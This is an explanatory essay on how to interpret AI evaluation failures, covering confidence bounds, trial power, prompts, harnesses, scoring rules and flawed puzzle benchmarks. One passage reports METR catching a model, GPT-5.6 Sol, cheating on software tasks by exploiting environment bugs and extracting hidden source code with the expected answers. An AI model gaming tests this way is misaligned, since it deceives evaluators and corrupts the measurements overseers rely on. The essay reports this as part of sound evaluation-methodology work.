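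Firestone describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned many of the relations, such as whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but they did no better, or hardly better, than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different. Their success with touching and enclosing shows that they could take in the pictures and answer in the required form, which rules out several explanations for the failure other than a missing ability. This success doesn't directly measure how often the test would detect the ability to tell same from different in networks that had it, but it makes a high detection rate much more believable.

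Kim and colleagues wrote that feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output without feedback, have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Firestone (2020) also thought that the difference from human vision was probably deep. Contrary to these earlier suggestions, Funke, Borowski and colleagues reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The controls were good evidence about the nine networks that Kim and colleagues had trained, but could not show what a feedforward network with a different design or different training would do.

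### No successes in ten attempts, or in a hundred

A model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so careful testers repeat the test. If the model succeeds at a rate *s* and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − s)ⁿ. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on *s* is the value at which this probability is 5%, or s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With any higher success rate, the model would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

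The 95% upper confidence bound on a system's success rate is about 26% after ten attempts with no successes, and about 3% after a hundred. For a large number of attempts, the bound is roughly three divided by that number. Showing with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1% requires 299 failures in a row.

These bounds are often higher than people expect. In the study by Lee and colleagues, six agents failed the integrity condition on all 15 papers. Those results are compatible with a success rate of up to 18% for each agent. If two failed research projects are treated as independent attempts at the same kind of task, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%.

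Even an upper bound of 3% on a model's success rate doesn't justify the word "cannot", because a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

The larger problem is that the attempts are rarely independent. They all use the same weights, and usually the same prompt and harness, so one misunderstood instruction can spoil every attempt. Bowman observes that once someone finds an appropriate way to prompt a model for a task, the model often does well consistently across examples of it. In such cases, the earlier failures had a common cause, so a hundred of them were only slightly stronger evidence of inability than one.

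Similar tasks cause the same difficulty. Fodor cites a study that found that language models' results on different questions from one benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the questions are similar in meaning. Suppose a test consists of ten problems, each in ten versions, and a model that can solve one version of a problem can solve them all. Only ten of the hundred results are then independent, and the upper bound on the model's success rate after no successes is 26% instead of 3%. If the versions are only partly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.5, the hundred results are equivalent to roughly 18 independent ones and the bound is about 15%. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test.

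### A trial that found no difference

A negative result can also be a comparison that finds no effect, and the detection rate of such a comparison is called its statistical *power*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work that could have harmful uses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks without human guidance. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

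The main measure was whether participants finished a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't establish that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory. The ratio between the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

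The trial was much less sensitive than the team had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to succeed, and had chosen the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But hardly anyone in either group finished. The team later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and then learned only that the difference was not significant, should still put the probability of a doubling at about 40%.

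Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimate that access to a language model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The team did not plan the combined analysis in advance, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison would have deserved if more people had finished. Still, it suggests a modest benefit rather than none.

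The trial makes a benefit of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely for people like these using the models of mid-2025. The results also contradict a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the LLM group would finish the sequence. Only four of 77 did, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill with them all change.

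The result is even weaker evidence about what the models themselves could do. Two in five people in the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The participants' inexperience in asking models for advice is an auxiliary factor if the question is whether the models could have given good laboratory advice. But the trial set out to study whether access to a model helps beginners, and their inexperience is part of that question, so removing it would have spoiled the result. Whether a factor is auxiliary depends on the claim being tested, so the same null result can be fair evidence about what novices gain but poor evidence about what a model can do.

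### Are successes more reliable than failures?

Bowman wrote in 2023 that positive results on "well-designed measures are much more reliable than negative results". He reasoned that a model may fail a task because of how the question is worded, then succeed when someone rewords it. A model has fewer ways to succeed at a hard task by accident.

Testing this claim requires dropping the assumption that systems without the ability never pass. Suppose they pass with probability *f*, and systems with the ability pass with probability *d*. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by *d*/*f*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). As long as *d* is greater than *f*, a pass moves the odds further than a failure exactly when *f* is smaller than 1 − *d*, which means that systems without the ability pass less often than systems with it fail.

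Bowman is right about tests that are hard to pass by accident and easy to fail for irrelevant reasons. If models with the ability pass such a test 30% of the time and models without it pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%. Asking a model for a long program that has to run correctly on new data is often a test of this kind.

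In many tests, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If 90% of systems with an ability pass a test, and 20% of those without it also pass, a pass raises the probability that a system has the ability from 50% to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. Fodor gives reasons to think that false passes are common. On SciEval, a benchmark of science questions, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. He attributes the difference to public questions in the model's training data. In another study he describes, researchers wrote a dummy program that gave the same output to every instruction, formatted to trick automated judges. The trick worked about 80% of the time even when GPT-4 was the judge.

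Bowman could reply that a test with leaked questions or a gullible judge isn't well designed. This defends his claim but narrows it, because a reader who sees only a high score usually doesn't know how many false passes the test allows. The claim should therefore apply only where someone has checked for false passes, for instance by giving the model unpublished questions.

Bowman thinks some failures are not caused by the prompt. He lists handling negation as a systematic weakness of the models of the time, because they kept failing at it even when researchers made an honest effort to get good results.

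### When an excuse counts

Sceptics have good reason to worry that any failure can be explained away. If a model fails, its defenders blame the prompt, and if it fails again with a better prompt, they blame the time limit and then something else. If no failure can count against an ability, the claim that the model has it is empty.

Psychologists have used the distinction between competence and performance to reveal hidden ability, as in the puppet-show experiments with infants, but also to confirm a lack of ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. To get around this limitation, researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar that lets people build new sentences. Firestone takes this as better evidence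 that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

An excuse of this kind is a hypothesis about what caused the failure, so whoever offers it should have evidence besides the failure itself. Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor actually lower performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability in question. They accept, for example, that a model's difficulty in answering explicit questions about grammar is such a factor, separate from its sensitivity to grammar, because researchers often get better results by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence.

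The second condition can be hard to apply, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb and colleagues had found that language models match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

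Part of this dispute can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, models that count badly should fail the scrambled puzzles more often, and a model should recover when given help with counting. The help must not solve the puzzle by itself, so a careful tester would also give the same help to a system known to be bad at analogies and check that it still fails. Experiments cannot settle whether counting is separate from analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf think it is, and note that people who solve the puzzles also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the alphabet. Someone who regards keeping track of positions as part of analogical reasoning will not accept bad counting as an excuse, even if the model recovers.

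According to Millière and Rathkopf, the most direct check is to look inside the model. They describe research on small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Partway through training, a network already contained a working general method for adding, but it still did badly on new sums because memorised answers interfered. Its score improved once further training had removed these answers. By looking inside the network, researchers could identify both the ability and the obstacle without relying on the score. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge, however, that researchers can sometimes find what looks like a mechanism in a network that makes no real use of it.

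If a system still fails after testers remove the supposed obstacle, the case against the ability becomes stronger. Suppose a model fails a test with a detection rate of 30%, and this lowers the probability that it has the ability from 50% to 41%. Its defenders blame the harness, so the testers replace it and use controls to establish that the new test has a detection rate of 80%. If the model fails again, and nothing else could have spoiled both tests, the probability drops to about 12%.

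### Fodor's case for a real lack of competence

Fodor argues that for many reasoning tasks, models' failures can no longer be explained away. His evidence comes mainly from *adversarial tests*, in which researchers deliberately make tasks hard for the model, often by changing something that shouldn't matter. In one study of stories about people with false beliefs, GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions of the task and nothing right on two slightly different ones. In another, it solved over 95% of a set of logical inference problems, but only about 40% after researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises. Adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 percentage points.

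He concludes that the models never learned the structure of these problems and passed the ordinary versions with the help of shortcuts. This is a serious argument because the good scores on the ordinary versions work much like a positive control, showing that the model can read the question, follow the format and produce an answer. The usual auxiliary factors therefore can't easily explain why it fails when the question changes a little.

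The weak point is the assumption that the changes don't matter. Irrelevant information makes a problem harder for people as well, since they have to recognize that it is irrelevant. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of human competence, and giving people the altered questions too guards against this. Fodor cites one such comparison, in which ChatGPT judged about 35% of ungrammatical sentences correctly and people judged 75% correctly. The difference is large, but people still got a quarter of the sentences wrong, and nobody concluded that they don't know their own language.

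Some of the evidence also points to partial competence. When researchers changed only the names and numbers in a set of arithmetic problems, scores fell by between one and nine percentage points. Models that had simply memorised the answers would have done far worse. Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points, but it lowered the score of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, by 17. This is still a weakness, but its size varies too much between models for it to be a fixed property of all of them.

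Fodor's argument is weakest where he relies on models working differently from people. Language models trained on neuroscience articles with the characters reversed predicted the results of experiments slightly better than models trained on normal text. He takes this as a sign that models don't use the features of a text that people use, and he is probably right. But Millière and Rathkopf argue that an unfamiliar method doesn't show a lack of competence, because what matters is whether the method works on new cases. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the view that an unfamiliar method does show a lack of competence.

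The BERT experiment is much better evidence for Fodor because the researchers identified the statistical quirks in the training problems, showed that BERT had used them, and found that it failed on problems without them. Critics who attribute a success to a shortcut need this kind of independent evidence, as do defenders who attribute a failure to an auxiliary factor. GPT-4's scores on the false-belief stories are, on their own, consistent with either a shortcut that works only for some versions or a real ability that something in the other versions disrupts. Someone who thinks GPT-4 used a shortcut should be able to identify it and predict which new stories GPT-4 will get wrong.

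## How the test setup changes the score

A test's detection rate depends on its setup as much as on its questions. A model with unchanged weights can go from failing most tasks to solving nearly all of them when a tester changes the instructions, the answer format, the amount of computation, the harness or the scoring rule. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance on a task, mostly by looking for a setup that suits the model.

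### Instructions and answer format

Millière and Rathkopf discuss an early example from grammar tests. In 2024, Hu and Frank gave language models pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences without asking anything. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, but which test is fair depends on the claim. Probabilities are the fairer test of whether a model is sensitive to grammar, but a teacher who wants a model to mark essays needs the explicit judgments.

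A second dispute was about whether people and models had received the same preparation. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested clauses. For example, "are" has to agree with "keys" in "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old". Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When he reran the test with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

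The examples could have taught the models the pattern of the answers, but training and feedback could have taught it to the people too. Lampinen's rerun refutes the claim that the models couldn't do the task. It doesn't settle whether models or people are better at it, because nobody knows how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to a training session for a person.

Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell disagree over whether counting spoiled the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, and that dispute is also partly about the setup. Lewis and Mitchell's results are fair evidence about models that have neither a Python interpreter nor an elaborate prompt to help them count. They are much weaker evidence that language models can't solve such puzzles in any setup, because a tester can easily supply an interpreter.

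Answer format still affects the scores of newer models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same benchmark questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised scores by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so neither format is harder on every test. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones.

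### Computation at answer time

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the tester can usually set how long it can be. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that allowing more reasoning raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat an internal computation many times without producing any text. In one question, someone putting glow sticks in mason jars needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but with more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who stopped the model early would have recorded a failure of common sense.

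A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. A system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at six levels of reasoning effort. The foundation used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

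| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. It was still rising at the last step, so 62.7% may not be the most Astra could achieve even in that harness. However, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The run at maximum effort had the lowest total cost of the six, perhaps because a model that reasons longer about each move wastes fewer moves.

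In the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort hardly mattered. All six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, and differences that small may be noise. Astra did much better there with no reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning in the other harness. So when a model does badly with little reasoning, a tester can't assume that the lack of reasoning is the cause.

### What the harness contributes

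OpenAI had already looked into the effect of the harness in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, attributes much of the low score to the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The staff built a version that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the official harness made the model look much further behind people than it was with the new one.

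OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and it ran this comparison itself on games that anyone can practise on. The results for Astra are better evidence because ARC Prize ran both harnesses and used games outside the public set. The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from runs at different levels of effort, but the gap is almost as large when both runs use maximum effort.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three models and three harnesses to measure how much each contributes to the variation in scores. They used 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bugs. The minimal harness gave the model the whole history of its work, didn't retry failed tool calls and checked nothing. The improved harness condensed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after errors.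 The full harness also checked the work at every step and could go back to an earlier state. The team ran each combination twice and averaged the percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

*Variance* measures how widely numbers spread around their average. In a complete grid like this one, the variance of the scores divides exactly into three parts:

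total variance = variance of the models' averages + variance of the harnesses' averages + interaction

The interaction is the variance that arises because a harness helps some models more than others, though in practice it also includes chance variation between runs. For these nine scores, the harnesses' averages account for 87.6% of the variance, the models' averages for 2.9%, and interaction and chance for the remaining 9.5%. In a related comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that the variance from changing the harness was, on average, 7.8 times the variance from changing the model. Each harness also had a different top-scoring model.

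These figures would be different in another grid. The team deliberately chose three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, so there was little difference between models to find. The minimal harness was also deliberately bare, and without it the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.4. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they restrict their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. Still, every model gained at least 8.5 points between the minimal and the full harness, which shows that changing the harness can matter more than switching between comparable models.

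Their evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. They report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in a standardized harness called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in SEAL, so by these figures the choice of harness made about twice as much difference as the choice of model. But the figures are second-hand, taken from a leaderboard page by the software vendor Morph. Public harnesses also differ in many ways, and different teams built them with different budgets, so we can't tell which feature caused the 9.5-point increase.

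### Do harnesses agree on which model is better?

If every harness raised all models equally, a tester could still trust the ranking of the models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested how far that is true with 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the standing of the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. When there are many tasks, the measure is approximately

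agreement = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × harness)]

where V(model) is the variance from differences between models that persist across harnesses, and V(model × harness) is the variance from advantages that a model has only in particular harnesses.

Agreement between harnesses was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. On Online-Mind2Web, the advantages specific to a harness are between five and six times as large as the differences between models that persist across harnesses. Both estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval is 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard and almost zero to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web. These intervals don't overlap, so it is fairly safe to say that harnesses agree much better on some benchmarks than on others.

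Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, had a reliability of at least 0.94 on all nine benchmarks. The same leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a system without being a reliable guide to which model is better.

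Another of their results matters more for claims of inability than the rankings do. They estimate an 84% probability that the harness has more influence than the model on which tasks a system solves. Two harnesses can have the same overall score while each solves tasks that the other fails. Anyone who claims that a model can't do a specific task should therefore try a second harness, even one with no better average score.

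Gringras attributes a much smaller share of the variation to the harness. In his main study, with six models and 60,112 scored answers, the type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. His benchmarks consist of questions rather than long tasks, so the harness has less effect on the outcome. His percentages also refer to the variation across all outcomes on four very different benchmarks, while the 87.6% refers to nine averages on one set of tasks. Because the total variation in his study is large, a small share of it can still be an important effect.

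An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. One of Gringras's harnesses, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts and gives them to several copies of the model. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras found that the splitting often removed the multiple-choice options before the copies saw the question. The tester would have thought the models were taking a multiple-choice test, when they were often answering open-ended questions.

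### The scoring rule

Scoring is also part of the setup, and it can change a result after the model has finished. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

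Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
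| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done honestly. But that failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model never showed whether it could have solved the task by permitted means. Counting the attempt as a success would credit the model with solving a problem it avoided. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the set are meant to take people 16 hours or more, so estimates above that length rest on very little data even without cheating.

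METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and running the model again. METR also suspects that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating.

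How ordinary answers are scored can matter just as much. Gringras used a language model to judge whether models had refused a request. He found that a simpler keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

### Which setup should count

The right setup depends on the claim. A comparison of two models should test both under the same conditions, or the result may only show that one had a better harness. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the comparable figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and says that TNW's own launch coverage had used the wrong pair.

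The same conditions can still favor one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a long task, so deleting it handicaps them in a way that might not affect a model trained differently. ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different abilities. If the claim is that a model can't work out the rules of a new game, the loss of its memory is an auxiliary factor. But keeping good notes is part of what the test should measure if the claim is that the model can't manage a long task without special support. For a general comparison, it is safer to test every model in several harnesses, as Hardy and colleagues recommend.

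A claim about what is *possible* needs to be tested with the best setup anyone has found. The best score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and how close it is to the real limit depends on how thoroughly testers have searched for better setups. If the score is still rising with effort, as Astra's was in the Standard harness, the tester has stopped too early to conclude that the model cannot do the task. That conclusion is much more credible if several quite different changes to the prompt, the tools and the memory make no difference than if the tester has only tried many versions of one prompt.

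Elicitation can also involve removing things. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by Vercel, a web hosting company, that its agent went from solving 80% of its tasks to all of them when developers cut its tools from fifteen to two.

Searching for the best setup can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks of some kind in each of 20 setups, and a tester tries each setup on a different random sample of 100 tasks. Every true success rate is 50%, but the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 59% by luck alone. Testers can avoid this error by choosing a setup on one set of tasks and measuring the success rate on a new set. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. This is a serious problem for claims about how often a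 model succeeds. It is a smaller problem for the claim that the model *can* do a task, because a genuine success supports that claim even if it came in the twentieth setup.

Someone who plans to use a system should test it in the setup they will use. OpenAI argues for testing with retained reasoning and condensed histories because its own products work that way. That reason applies to users of those products, but not to a company that connects the same model to its own software and deletes the reasoning. Until the company installs a better harness, it should go by the lower score. The same applies to safety results. Gringras's figures show that testing Claude Opus 4.6 directly for sycophancy would mislead anyone who then put it into a map-reduce harness.

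### When the harness does the work

A sceptic may object that a rich enough harness does the task for the model, so the higher score is not evidence of the model's ability. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned set. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

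The script did so well because the harness retried failed downloads, fetched all the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. The scoring rule further hid the problem because it checked the submission's format and the agent's own report instead of the records. It gave a set of invented records the same mark as the correct ones.

The team then left all these decisions to the models and compared their submissions with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models now scored between 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. Correcting only the scoring would not have been enough. In a further test of seven of the models on one task, all seven submitted identical files in the original harness, so even a perfect scoring rule gave them the same mark.

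But a bare harness can produce false failures. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the harness handled the pages and wrote the final file. When Llama had to do everything itself, it submitted an empty file and scored zero. That score is correct for the whole job, but it is weak evidence of Llama's ability to collect records. The team also had to exclude a task that required writing out 750 rows. Every model it tried had done badly on that task because the rows exceeded the amount of text a model could submit at once, a limit unrelated to judgment.

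Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a principle that answers most of the objection. A score is evidence of a model's ability only if the harness leaves the model every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. The harness can handle anything else. If ComtradeBench is meant to measure how an agent copes with faults and duplicates, the harness mustn't deal with them, but it could still help write a long file.

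A tester can check how much the harness contributes by running it with a script or a weak model in place of the model under test. If this control scores almost as well, as it did on ComtradeBench, most of the score comes from the harness. The ARC-AGI-3 results pass a rough version of this check. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and a condensed history. Astra had similar support and scored over 96% at every level of effort. The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison isn't exact, but if memory alone were enough to solve the games, Sol should have come much closer to Astra's score.

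Tools that a model makes for itself are a harder case. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. The harness supplied only a place to run the programs, so Astra still had to discover the rules itself. But because the human testers had no such workspace, ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

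The contents of a harness matter more than its size. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness. If Nvidia supplied a general memory and a way to run code, this is strong evidence that the model could work out the games and that the earlier harness had held it back. If the harness contained hints from people who had studied the games, they deserve part of the credit. Either way, the result would count against the claim that no current AI system can clear these levels, because a system includes the harness as well as the model.

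## When the test is at fault

A better harness can't help a model when a question has no correct answer or the scorer rejects correct answers. Such faults lower a test's detection rate, sometimes to zero, and they are easy to miss because a table of scores doesn't separate wrong answers from correct answers marked wrong. The best-known dispute about them began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the reasoning models they tested failed completely once simple puzzles grew past a certain size.

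### Four puzzles that grow

The team chose four puzzles because it could make them harder one step at a time, and because models were less likely to have memorised them than published mathematics problems.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
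| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to *n* | Depends on the model, complete by 30 blocks |

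Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. A program replayed the moves in each answer and rejected the answer if any move was illegal, but it accepted solutions that were longer than necessary.

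On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as those with it. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model scored about zero. The amount of reasoning grew with the puzzle at first but, oddly, shrank as the models approached the size at which they failed, although most were far below their token limits. When Shojaee and colleagues put a correct algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is close to a claim about a whole kind of system, but their data are about particular models in one setup.

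### Lists too long to write

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model uses about ten tokens per move, so the full answer would take around 328,000 tokens, about five times the 64,000-token budget. The answer for 12 discs fits within that budget, but the answer for 13 doesn't. Models were therefore certain to score zero above 12 discs, and those scores contained no information about the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised version of their paper.

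Some models also declined to write lists that would have fitted within their output limits. Lawrence Chan reran some of the puzzles and found that, with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through the moves. This plausibly explains the drop in reasoning, since a model writes less when it doesn't work through the moves. Shojaee and colleagues only analysed answers in the requested format, so outright refusals shouldn't have counted as failures, but a wrong list after a disclaimer would have passed their filter.

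Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the length of the answers can't explain the whole pattern. He grants that Shojaee and colleagues should have dealt with the token limit, but notes that the models were already failing at eight discs. By Lawsen's estimate, the 255 moves needed for eight discs take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in an eight-disc tower typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early to save space would have left a short list of correct moves.

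Lawsen now concedes that the collapse comes well before the limits. His first version assumed that models write out the complete list again at every step of their reasoning, which put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where the models failed. Readers told him that models don't do this, and his corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs. He still holds that the models were choosing to stop, but he has no evidence of that for eight discs.

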